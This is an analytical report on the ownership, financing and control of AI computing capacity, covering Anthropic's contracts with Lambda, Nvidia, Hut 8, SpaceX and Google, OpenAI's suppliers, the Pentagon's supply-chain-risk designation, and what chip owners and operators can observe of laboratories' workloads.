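Anthropic has a contract worth about $35 billion to buy computing capacity from Lambda, a neocloud in which Nvidia is an investor. Lambda bought Nvidia chips to install at a campus that Hut 8 is building in Nueces County, Texas. Nvidia holds the lease on the data centre, according to Financial Express, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

Hut 8 announced in July 2026 that an unnamed company with a high credit rating had signed 15-year leases for the whole campus, which has a planned capacity of 700 megawatts. Hut 8 expects the campus to cost about $20 billion. Nvidia's agreement with Hut 8 came a few weeks before Lambda and Anthropic finalised theirs.

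Nvidia's lease gives Hut 8's lenders a financially strong company to collect from, much as Google's guarantee does for TeraWulf's lenders. But Nvidia takes on a larger commitment than Google, because a tenant owes the rent even if it never finds anyone to use the space. Nvidia also gains a say over which cloud company gets the space, which a guarantor does not normally have before a default.

The terms between Nvidia and Lambda are not public. Financial Express says it is unclear how much Lambda will pay for the space and whether Nvidia will receive a share of the revenue. In July Nvidia announced a programme that offers neoclouds credit support in exchange for part of their cloud revenue. Nobody has confirmed that the Lambda contract is part of this programme, and Nvidia has reportedly paused parts of it.

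Lambda may not have secured its place in the building either. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an analysis of the prospectus that Anthropic updated on 2 November, reports that about $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment ends if Lambda fails to secure its lease on the facility. If Nvidia is the main tenant, the lease Lambda needs is probably a sublease from Nvidia. Nvidia, which sold Lambda the chips, would then also decide whether Lambda could install them there.

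Lambda's share of the campus is uncertain. Enterprise DNA (2026), a business website, gives 350 megawatts, half of the planned total, but the companies have not confirmed this. A similar contract makes the number plausible. Anthropic agreed to pay Nscale, another Nvidia-backed neocloud, $45 billion over six years for about 460 megawatts in West Virginia, or roughly $16.3 million per megawatt per year. If the Lambda contract also lasts six years, 350 megawatts would cost about $16.7 million per megawatt per year.

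Both contracts help to pay for buildings that do not exist yet. Nscale can use Anthropic's promise as collateral for the loans it needs to build. According to the prospectus wording quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, Nscale only has to make its "best efforts" to find the money. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments can be terminated or depends on conditions such as a supplier's financing, facilities or permits. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that amount by September 2027. The headline value of a neocloud contract is therefore a poor guide to how much capacity the laboratory can count on.

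### SpaceX and its competitors

In a shorter chain, SpaceX runs the Colossus data centres and sells part of their capacity to two competitors, Anthropic and Google. The original contract with Anthropic, at $1.25 billion a month, runs through May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which cites SpaceX's prospectus.

That price no longer covers the whole relationship. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus, which Reuters saw in September, put possible spending with xAI at up to $84.5 billion through 2029. By the time Anthropic published the document in late October, the figure had risen to $120.5 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) attributes the $120.5 billion to a series of deals signed between May and October.

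Anthropic expects to start paying about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026, once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1 Shows $895 Billion in Spending Commitments* (2026). Either company can end the agreements at short notice after an initial period, so the $120.5 billion is a maximum.

SpaceX's accounts suggest that the increase had begun by the summer. A customer that SpaceX calls Customer B paid it $5.03 billion in the third quarter, or 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, although neither company's filing does. Three months at the original price would have cost $3.75 billion.

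Under a smaller contract, Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, or about $30 billion over 33 months. For 110,000 GPUs, that is roughly $8,400 per chip per month, or $11.50 an hour. This is far above the 93 cents an hour estimated earlier for Anthropic's leased TPUs, but that estimate covers only the hardware, and SpaceX also has to provide the building, electricity and staff. The two kinds of chip also differ in speed.

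Google designs its own chips and owns more computing power than any other company, yet it is renting Nvidia GPUs from a competitor. Joe Allen, an investment manager at Mariner's Bright Meadow group, told Bloomberg that available infrastructure is still the limiting factor and that companies are going to great lengths to get it. Google also supplies Anthropic with TPUs and cloud service, although its Gemini models compete with Claude. Anthropic also buys computing from the company that rents GPUs to Google, which is another of Anthropic's direct competitors.

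It is less certain who owns every chip in the Colossus buildings. Forlini describes the GPUs that Anthropic uses as SpaceX's property, but VCI owns the equipment it leases to a subsidiary of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. News reports often call a company the owner of chips it leases from another company, so VCI could still be the legal owner of some of those GPUs.

If the chips that SpaceX rents out include VCI's, the chain has another link. VCI would own the chips, the xAI subsidiary would lease them, SpaceX would sell the capacity, and Anthropic or Google would run models on them. The subsidiary would owe VCI rent even if the final customer left. The lease might also require VCI's consent before anyone else could use the chips, as equipment leases often do. An inventory matching VCI's machines to particular customers would show whether SpaceX rents them out.

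SpaceX has no known guarantor for these contracts. Cape Fear Advisors point out that SpaceX borrows on its own credit, while many of Anthropic's newer suppliers have to raise money against their contracts with Anthropic. SpaceX had also already built much of the capacity for its own laboratory, so Anthropic could start using it without waiting for lenders to approve a new site.

### OpenAI's suppliers

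OpenAI gets most of its computing from larger or older companies that own the chips and take on much of the borrowing. In the simplest case, Microsoft buys the chips, runs them in its data centres and sells cloud services to OpenAI. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of those services, though the two companies renegotiated in April 2026. Microsoft also rents capacity from neoclouds, so some of the computing it sells OpenAI may run on a third company's hardware.

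Oracle's chain is longer. The first site of Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure programme with Oracle, SoftBank and the Emirati investor MGX, is in Abilene, Texas. The developer Crusoe built the data centre, which belongs to a joint venture that includes Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl, and Oracle leases it. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that Oracle would buy about $40 billion of Nvidia chips for the site and lease their computing power to OpenAI. Later that year, OpenAI said a wider agreement with Oracle was worth more than $300 billion over five years.

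Oracle owes rent to the building's owners whether or not OpenAI pays Oracle. The landlord's lenders can rely on Oracle's credit without a separate guarantee, much as Hut 8's lenders can rely on Nvidia's. Unlike Nvidia in Texas, Oracle also owns the chips and runs the cloud service. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would be left with both an expensive building and expensive hardware.

CoreWeave, a neocloud, had contracts with OpenAI worth up to $22.4 billion by September 2025. It leases many of its data centres from other companies and often borrows through subsidiaries that hold the chips. In July 2025 it announced that a subsidiary was borrowing $2.6 billion to buy equipment for one of the OpenAI contracts. As with AI XPV, lenders finance chips against a laboratory's promised payments. But here the borrower belongs to the company that runs the chips, and OpenAI buys a service from CoreWeave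 rather than leasing the machines.

Journalists have also reported that Nvidia is providing a guarantee for an OpenAI campus in Ohio. If it covers the rent, it would protect the landlord and its lenders, as Google's guarantee does at the Fluidstack sites. If it covers payments for the chips, it would protect whoever financed the hardware, as Broadcom's does for AI XPV. Either way, Nvidia would have a financial interest in OpenAI's success beyond selling chips to OpenAI's suppliers.

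### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic uses the name "Anthropic Direct" for leasing chips itself and placing them in dedicated sites that other companies operate on its behalf. Anthropic does not own the sites, although Forlini describes the arrangement as essentially setting up its own data centres. Its partners find the land, arrange the power, and provide and manage the buildings. The Fluidstack sites follow this model, and Anthropic's prospectus names Fluidstack USA I Inc. as a provider of development and operations services. The first Anthropic Direct data centre opened in 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

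Anthropic commits to the site early because buildings and power connections take a long time. It waits to commit to the chips, which cost more, until it has a better idea of what it needs. It then leases the chips, and a contractor runs them. In an ordinary cloud purchase, Amazon or Google would make most of these decisions and charge Anthropic for the finished service.

Hut 8 is designing two sites for Anthropic, one in Louisiana for Google's TPUs and one in Texas for Nvidia chips. Global Data Center Hub argues that a building leased today can take whichever chips are available when it is finished, but Hut 8's projects suggest that the choice is narrower in practice. Racks from different makers can need different power and cooling equipment, so changing the type of chip late in construction could be slow or expensive.

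Anthropic expects the direct approach to be cheaper over time. The contracts described above allow a rough comparison:

| Item | Approximate cost per megawatt per year |
|---|---|
| Building rent at Lake Mariner ($6.7 billion, ten years, 360 megawatts) | $1.9 million |
| TPU rent in the AI XPV estimate ($8.2 billion a year, about 1,000 megawatts) | $8.2 million |
| Building and chip rent together | $10.1 million |
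| Finished capacity from Nscale ($45 billion, six years, 460 megawatts) | $16.3 million |

Anthropic saves money only if electricity, Fluidstack's fees and maintenance total less than the gap of about $6 million. Nscale will supply Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems, which may do more work per megawatt than the TPUs. On this comparison, Anthropic appears to have room to save money, but a given amount of work may not cost less.

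The saving over short-term rentals is better documented. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026 and told investors that this compute cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. It plans to replace these rentals as its dedicated sites open. Cape Fear Advisors expect Anthropic to give up the SpaceX capacity first, based on their own reading of the filings.

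Leasing directly also moves some of the cloud company's risks to Anthropic. If a building is late, Anthropic may have no working site for chips it has agreed to lease. Its Broadcom equipment leases last five years, but some of its power and data-centre agreements have initial terms of 20 years. Anthropic must therefore fill those sites with several generations of chips or keep paying for space and power it no longer wants. At some planned sites with gas-fired generators, it has also agreed to pay for fuel, with no cap on the cost.

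Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic guaranteed a data-centre provider's contract to buy electricity, for up to $500 million. At the Fluidstack sites, Anthropic instead benefits from Google's credit, which helps developers borrow.

Anthropic still relies heavily on its larger partners. It acknowledges in its prospectus that some cloud providers and chip suppliers have funded part of the construction or supported the borrowing for it. In Project North Star, for example, if the chips sold for less than 72.5% of the amount outstanding, Broadcom would cover the difference, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. At the Fluidstack sites, Anthropic needs Google as a chip supplier and as a guarantor of the buildings, although Google neither owns nor runs the machines.

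In a newer project, Macquarie Asset Management and GIC, a Singaporean state investment fund, have formed a partnership with Anthropic called Theseus Infrastructure. The Next Web's *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres* reports that the partnership will develop, operate and lease data centres for Anthropic alone. Anthropic would then rent directly from the developer, without an intermediary such as Fluidstack holding the lease.

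Cloud services will remain a large part of Anthropic's computing supply for years. The draft prospectus that Reuters saw lists minimum commitments of $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft, about $252 billion in total. Anthropic is also leasing chips directly, so it will occupy several places in these chains at once.

### Who does what in each chain

The table lists the parties as reported by December 2026. "Guarantor" means a company that has promised to pay if another party defaults, so it excludes Nvidia and Oracle where they are tenants and owe the rent themselves.

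| Case | Owner of the chips | Owner of the building | Operator of the machines | Guarantor | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic at the Fluidstack sites | AI XPV | Developers' project companies; TeraWulf's subsidiary at Lake Mariner | Fluidstack | Google for the building debt; Broadcom for the senior chip debt | Anthropic |
| Lambda contract | Lambda | Hut 8; Nvidia is the tenant | Lambda runs the cloud service; Hut 8 runs the building | None confirmed | Anthropic |
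| SpaceX and Anthropic | SpaceX, possibly with some VCI chips | SpaceX; Colossus 2 has had outside investors | SpaceX | None known | Anthropic |
| SpaceX and Google | SpaceX, possibly with some VCI chips | SpaceX; exact site unconfirmed | SpaceX | None known | Google |
| OpenAI through Microsoft | Microsoft, and possibly neoclouds | Microsoft or its landlords | Microsoft or its suppliers | None known | OpenAI |
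| OpenAI through Oracle at Abilene | Oracle | Joint venture including Crusoe and Blue Owl; Oracle is the tenant | Oracle | None known | OpenAI |
| OpenAI through CoreWeave | CoreWeave and its subsidiaries | Often outside landlords | CoreWeave | Varies by loan | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's Ohio campus | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Nvidia, according to news reports | OpenAI |

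## Who can cut off, take back or reassign the chips

The company that owns the chips often has little power over a tenant that pays on time, but the company that runs the machines can stop a model within minutes, even if its contract doesn't allow it. Anthropic's contracts show how these powers differ, because it leases some of its chips, buys others as a cloud service and rents the rest from a competitor.

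### While the user pays the rent

An equipment lease gives the user the right to use the chips for a fixed period. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, the owner may not interfere with that use while the lease is in force. If the owner mainly provides finance and the user chose the equipment, as seems to be the case with AI XPV, the user must keep paying once it has accepted the machines, even if they perform worse than expected.

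The owner keeps some rights that protect its property. Equipment leases often let the owner inspect the machines and require the tenant to keep them at an agreed site. Many also require the tenant to use them legally, which gives a passive owner its most plausible way to object to what a model does. If the tenant used the chips illegally, the owner could claim a breach, give the tenant time to correct it and then declare a default. The owner probably couldn't do this if the model was dangerous but legal.

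Outsiders cannot easily check how far Anthropic's leases follow this pattern. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic published a chip lease with its October prospectus, but that large parts of the commercial agreements are blacked out.

A passive owner would also need help to act. Fluidstack runs AI XPV's racks and could physically turn them off, but its customer is Anthropic. If Fluidstack turned them off at AI XPV's request while the rent was paid, it would probably be breaking its own contract.

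A company that rents chips can lose them because another company defaults. Suppose SpaceX rents some of VCI's GPUs to Anthropic, and the xAI subsidiary that leases them from VCI stops paying. VCI could generally take back the GPUs even if Anthropic had paid SpaceX in full, because a subtenant's rights normally depend on the main lease. Subtenants often ask for a non-disturbance agreement, in which the owner promises to let them keep using the equipment if they keep paying. Neither Anthropic nor SpaceX has said whether one exists for Colossus.

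### When a cloud company runs the machines

A cloud company sets an acceptable-use policy, which lists what customers may not do with the service, and it can block a customer's account without entering anyone else's building. Amazon's standard customer agreement, for example, lets the company suspend an account as soon as it gives notice if the customer's use creates a security risk, could harm other customers or could expose Amazon to legal liability.

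Cloud companies have cut off services because of customers' conduct. In January 2021 Amazon suspended the social network Parler with about a day's notice, saying that Parler had failed to remove violent posts, and a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for an Israeli military unit after journalists reported that the unit used them for mass surveillance. Neither customer was a leading AI laboratory or nearly as valuable to its supplier as Anthropic is to Amazon.

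OpenAI and Anthropic negotiate their own contracts, so the standard terms may not apply to them. Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft mostly cannot be cancelled unless a serious breach goes uncorrected, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), which cites Data Center Dynamics. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports that Anthropic can leave its Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a material breach.

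These clauses mainly stop Anthropic from leaving. We cannot tell from them whether Amazon can suspend Anthropic's access, because a supplier can block an account for a week without ending the contract. Amazon's shares in Anthropic do not add to its power here, because they carry no votes and Amazon has no seat on Anthropic's board.

### The 90-day exit at Colossus

SpaceX has the clearest known right to take capacity back from Anthropic, because it does not need a reason. After an initial period, either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Public descriptions of the initial period have changed several times.

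| Date in 2026 | Where the terms appeared | When either company could leave |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | SpaceX's first public filing | On 90 days' notice |
| Late May | Elon Musk's posts on X | After a 180-day lease, with 90 days' notice |
| 12 June | SpaceX's final prospectus | On 90 days' notice after the first three months |
| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus | On 90 days' notice after periods that end in January and March 2027 |

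Musk said SpaceX had agreed to lease Colossus to Anthropic for only six months. SpaceX's filing described payments through May 2029, and The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* noted that the filing did not mention a six-month lease. The terms in the June prospectus probably explain Musk's figure, since three months plus 90 days' notice is about six months.

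Under the June terms, either company could have left by early November 2026. Under the October terms, the earliest exits are in the spring of 2027. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts them at early April for one agreement and the end of May for the other. Infobae's dates are about a month later because it assumes the initial periods run to the end of January and the end of March.

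The short commitment was SpaceX's idea. Musk wrote that SpaceX would give Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" but might need the capacity back if computing power became very scarce, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

Officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then asked SpaceX why it had not filed the agreements. A company must generally publish a contract on which its business substantially depends. SpaceX cited the exit clause, saying that either party could leave "without adverse contractual consequences", and added that it could easily move the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models.

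SpaceX may not want to use all of the capacity it rents to Anthropic. It had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres, according to a Bloomberg report described in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceX's own researchers are more likely to want Anthropic's share of Colossus 2, because SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model there in May, according to the passage of its filing that Willison (2026) reproduced.

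SpaceX has a strong financial reason to keep the arrangement, since ending both agreements would lose it about $3.1 billion a month until it found other customers. In November an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts claimed that the deal would not continue past mid-2027. According to Infobae, Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. By mid-November there were no reports that either company had given notice.

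### Musk's "harm humanity" condition

Musk has publicly claimed a right to withdraw capacity because of how Anthropic's AI behaves. Shortly after the deal became public in May, he wrote that SpaceX would supply AI companies that were taking the right steps to make their technology good for humanity, and that it could take its computing power back from a customer whose AI acted in ways that "harm humanity". The software developer Willison (2026) copied the posts in full in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*.

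There is no public evidence that the contract contains this right. Fortune (2026) found that the condition was missing from the formal press release and could not establish whether it was in the contract. Willison and Cape Fear Advisors quote the two companies' prospectuses, and the quoted descriptions of the agreements include the 90-day exit but do not mention the behaviour of an AI system. The contract itself would settle the matter, but SpaceX argued that it did not have to file the contract, and Rijo's list of the exhibits to Anthropic's October prospectus does not include it.

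The condition would matter less once the initial periods end, because SpaceX can then give 90 days' notice for any reason, including a worry about Claude's behaviour. A separate right would matter if SpaceX wanted to act before then or cut Anthropic off immediately. Without such a right in the contract, a sudden cut-off would be a breach and Anthropic could sue. But SpaceX runs the machines, so Anthropic would be without them while the case was in court.

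Nobody has published a definition of "harm humanity" or said who would decide. Willison assumed Musk would decide himself, and called the condition a new kind of supply-chain risk for Anthropic. Musk's opinion of the company has changed quickly. On 12 February he called Claude "misanthropic and evil", according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Less than three months later he said he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff, asked how they make sure Claude is good for humanity, and been impressed. What he learned in those meetings may have changed his mind, but SpaceX was also about to gain a very large customer.

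### What a forced move would cost

The research firm PitchBook (2026) estimates that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. The estimate covers duplicate capacity, changes to Anthropic's software systems and the cost of slower responses.

PitchBook made this estimate when Anthropic was due to pay $1.25 billion a month, so it equals roughly two and a half to four months of fees. At $3.1 billion a month, the same number of months would cost about $7.4 billion to $12.4 billion. This update is rough because the software work would not grow in proportion to the number of chips. Neither range seems to include sales Anthropic would lose during the move, and both assume it could find somewhere to move.

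A company that loses its chips may find it harder to get replacements than to adapt its software to them. Anthropic already runs its models on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* in Tom's Hardware. It therefore has software and engineers for every major type of chip it might be offered. A laboratory that had used only Nvidia's chips would have more software to rewrite.

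At the full rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year. It expects to pay its longer-term suppliers, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom, about $46 billion in the year to September 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors. SpaceX's capacity costs more per unit, so it makes up a smaller share of Anthropic's computing power than of its spending, but the longer-term suppliers probably could not replace that capacity by spring 2027.

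If Anthropic lost some of its chips, its research would probably suffer before its customers did. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its computing costs in the first half of 2026, and free use of Claude accounted for up to another 7%, by Tom's Hardware's calculation. In the third quarter, about half of its $9.9 billion in computing and infrastructure costs was for short-term capacity. That amount is close to what SpaceX received from its Customer B.

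If Anthropic lost all of that short-term capacity, the remaining half of its computing capacity could still serve its users, assuming the earlier proportions. Most of the cut would fall on research and training. Anthropic competes by releasing better models, so it could not accept that for long, but it would have time to look for other chips.

### After a default

Anthropic's lenders have had to plan for a default because its commitments total about $900 billion and run for many years. The company is not close to missing a rent payment. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to UA.News, and raised about $81 billion more when it sold shares to the public in November.

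Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* reports that, under some of Anthropic's contracts, certain missed payments or other breaches could make a large part of its lease obligations due at once. They could also limit its use of the notes through which Broadcom has agreed to fund rent. Anthropic would then owe far more and have less funding to pay it, so both sides would have a strong reason to renegotiate before anyone removed the chips.

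If Anthropic filed for bankruptcy, US law would automatically stop the owner from seizing the racks without the court's permission. Anthropic could keep a lease by making up the missed payments, or give it up. It could also ask the court to transfer the lease to another company. The judge would consider whether the new company could meet its obligations, which would depend mainly on its finances.

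After a default on AI XPV's racks, Broadcom can have them sold or take over the lease, as capefearadvisors noted. Taking over the lease would give Broadcom the right to use roughly a gigawatt of TPUs. Broadcom designs chips and does not run a large cloud business, so it would probably need to find a customer for the TPUs.

Few companies could use that much equipment. If the vehicle buys about a million TPUs, all of them TPUv7s, they would have the computing power of about 2.3 million H100s, more than Epoch AI thinks any leading lab was using at the end of 2025. The new user would also need software written for TPUs. According to UA.News, Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA said that TPUs are harder to lease again than Nvidia's GPUs because fewer customers can use them.

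Google is the most obvious buyer if Anthropic fails. It designed the chips, already runs millions of them and could rent these out through its cloud business. It also backs the rent on the five data centres that hold the racks, so it could lose money if they stood empty. A buyer that left the racks in place would need an agreement with Fluidstack or the developers for space, power and staff, and Google already deals with these companies. Other buyers could take one site each, which would require much less money and fewer customers. If Google took all five, it would hold even more of the world's TPUs, most of which it already has.

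Broadcom's disclosed remedies focus on recovering money. Published accounts of them do not mention a safety or security review of the next user, although the full contracts could require one. Lenders commonly ask to approve a replacement tenant, but they would be checking its credit.

Government rules would cover only part of the gap. US export controls would restrict a sale to certain foreign buyers, and competition authorities might examine a purchase by Google. Neither process is designed to assess whether the new user tests its models properly or protects them from theft. The meetings Musk described with Anthropic are the closest thing to a safety review in any of these deals, and he held them before a lease and set the terms himself.

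### The Pentagon's designation

Governments can also pressure a laboratory through the companies it deals with. In early 2026 the US Defense Department and Anthropic disagreed over limits on the military's use of Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was concerned that the department could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones, and refused to drop the limits. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which allows the government to keep a supplier's products out of its systems and its contractors' work.

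The government used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the courts reached opposite results. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation under the first law was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge found that it punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, and the court issued a permanent injunction.

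On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the other designation. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which concerns the security of what the government buys. Anthropic argued that the law requires evidence of malicious intent. The majority disagreed and focused "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

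The judges were concerned about the control Anthropic keeps over its models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The court still found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. Anthropic had challenged the ruling by mid-November, but the designation remained in force.

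The designation bars Claude from Defense Department work, including work by contractors, but does not cover the whole federal government. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to keep looking for direct and indirect uses of Anthropic's technology in that Defense Department work.

The designation applies to the defence work of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which all do business with the US military. But renting computing power to Anthropic, unlike using Claude in that work, does not put Claude into a military system. According to published descriptions of its scope, the designation does not stop these companies from supplying Anthropic.

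The suppliers' behaviour fits that reading. In April, the month after the designation, Google and Broadcom announced their agreement to supply more TPUs. SpaceX, a major defence contractor, signed its first agreements with Anthropic in May and expanded them through October, by which time the appeals court had ruled. If the designation had put their military contracts at risk, the suppliers would probably have been more cautious.

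It could still affect them indirectly. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, according to Mint. These companies have to keep Claude out of one part of their business while selling it in the rest. A broader order banning defence contractors from any dealings with Anthropic would be far more serious, because it could cut Anthropic off from most of its chips without the government acting on the chips directly.

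The appeals court's reasoning could also apply to other companies. National Law Review says the government may now be able to use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. If a laboratory ran a military system on rented chips, for example, the chip operator's power to suspend service might raise similar concerns, though no court has yet ruled on such a case.

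### Are owners a useful check on laboratories?

It can seem reassuring that the most powerful AI systems run on other companies' hardware, because a supplier that noticed something dangerous could act in hours, while a regulator might take months. Anthropic also depends on several suppliers, so no single one can easily shut it down or protect it. This resembles the proposal in Sastry and colleagues' paper to require several parties' consent before a risky training run begins.

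The resemblance is weak because, under the paper's proposal, one refusal would prevent the run, whereas a chip supplier can usually withdraw only its own chips, and the laboratory could move the run to another supplier's. Anthropic can use four types of chip, which protects it from a supplier's commercial pressure but also makes any one supplier's safety objection easier to get around.

The contracts also give the least power to some of the owners most independent of the AI industry. Atlas SP, which effectively owns AI XPV, does not develop competing models, but it appears to have no say over what the racks compute while Anthropic pays. Broadcom's known rights to the racks begin only after a default. The suppliers with more immediate power, such as Google, Amazon and SpaceX, develop their own AI models, and Google and Amazon are also investors in Anthropic. According to Observer's *Dario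 Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that these overlapping roles can create incentives that do not fully match its own.

Taking back the chips would not necessarily make anyone safer. SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily find other customers for Anthropic's capacity. The chips would then run models from another company or from SpaceX itself, which might be less careful than Anthropic. To reduce a danger that comes from the amount of computing power in use, the owner would have to leave the chips idle and give up the income.

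The SpaceX agreements are the best evidence for critics of this power. After the initial periods, a competitor can take away a very large share of Anthropic's chips without giving a reason, and the published terms provide for no appeal. The Pentagon, by contrast, had to defend its decision before judges, who published their reasons and in one court ruled against it. The government can abuse its power too, as the California ruling found, but Anthropic could challenge it in court.

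The criticism applies less well to the other contracts. Under a lease, the owner can't take chips back from a paying tenant because it disapproves of the tenant. Long cloud contracts commit the supplier as well as the customer, although their suspension terms are unknown. Even SpaceX's power is limited, because the October terms gave Anthropic several more months before either side could give notice, and SpaceX would lose its largest customer if it used the clause.

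Under the publicly known terms, suppliers have real commercial power over laboratories, but any role they play in safety is accidental. A contract could make that role deliberate, but it would need to specify what behaviour justifies a cut-off, who other than a competitor judges it, and what happens to the chips afterwards. Anthropic has already agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, as the newsletter writer thezvi notes, and their findings could be used to trigger a cut-off. Lenders would probably resist such a clause or charge more for it, because a safety finding could then interrupt the payments their loans depend on.

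## What owners and operators can see of the work done on their chips

A supplier can act on a safety concern only if it knows about it, and most companies in a chip deal learn little about what the chips compute. The laboratory knows which model it is training, on what data and for how long. The company that runs the machines can count chip-hours (one chip in use for one hour) and measure network traffic. The landlord can measure power use, and the financial owner mainly knows whether the rent has been paid.

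### The view from each position

| Party | Example | What it can normally observe | What it cannot normally observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial owner | AI XPV | Rent, deliveries, location and condition of the racks | How busy the chips are and what they compute |
| Landlord | TeraWulf | Power and cooling | Which programs use the power |
| Machine operator | Fluidstack, SpaceX, Amazon | Chip-hours, network traffic, faults, sometimes the type of work | Code, training data and the model itself |
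| Laboratory | Anthropic | Everything its programs do, at every supplier | Little, apart from the state of hardware that others maintain |

The entry for the financial owner is based on ordinary equipment leases, because AI XPV's reporting terms are not public. The vehicle must know how many racks it has bought and where they went. An inspection would show whether the racks are in good condition, but not whether they were used that month to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

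Operators see far more than owners. For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies and read the privacy policies of large and small providers. Cloud companies already record what hardware each customer orders and how many hours it is in use, for billing. They also log power use and traffic between machines to find faults, and some measure how busy each chip is. They do not normally look at a customer's code or data.

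These records can show what type of work the chips are doing. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a very large training run to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with the chips exchanging data in regular patterns but having little contact with the internet. A service that answers users' requests, by contrast, constantly receives requests and sends replies.

### Keeping a rival from looking in

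How much an operator sees depends partly on how it rents out the machines. The operator often runs a hypervisor, software that runs beneath the customer's programs and lets the operator manage and monitor the computer. In a "bare metal" rental, the customer gets the whole machine and installs all the software. The operator still controls the network and can count chip-hours, but it may need the customer's help to find out what each chip is doing.

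A laboratory that has a whole site to itself gains some privacy because no other customer's programs share its machines, but it also loses some because the building's power meter readings now reflect only that laboratory's activity.

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but not while a program is running, because the chip has to work on unencrypted data. Confidential computing closes much of this gap with a protected area of the processor called a trusted execution environment. The chip carries a secret key from the factory. When a program starts, the chip takes a digital fingerprint of the software and signs it with that key. The laboratory checks the signature and only then sends the keys that unlock its model and data. The hardware then prevents the operator's administrators from reading anything in the protected area. Nvidia's H100 and some data-centre processors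 from AMD and Intel have this feature.

A laboratory has good reason to want this protection when the operator is a competitor. Anyone who copied a model's weights, the internal numbers set in training, would have the model without paying to train it. A rival could tell even from chip-hours and network traffic when a new model was in training or how quickly demand was growing. Anthropic has a competitor, SpaceX, as its operator at Colossus, but published accounts of the deal do not cover what SpaceX can observe or whether Anthropic uses confidential computing there.

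An operator's staff can also get close to the hardware, because data centres still need people to replace failed parts and connect new servers (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic's tie up with Elon Musk paves way for space data centers*). Electrical and magnetic signals from a chip can leak information even when its memory is protected. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers used physical signals to recover the design and weights of neural networks, and others in which they reconstructed users' text. Copying a leading model this way would probably be much harder, because such a model runs across many chips at once.

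Laboratories also rely on their suppliers' promises and self-interest. Cloud companies' terms generally forbid them to look at customer data without permission, except to keep the machines working or to obey a legal order. SpaceX would have a lot to lose if customers caught it spying. It now earns more than half its revenue by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

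### Cloud companies as intermediaries for regulators

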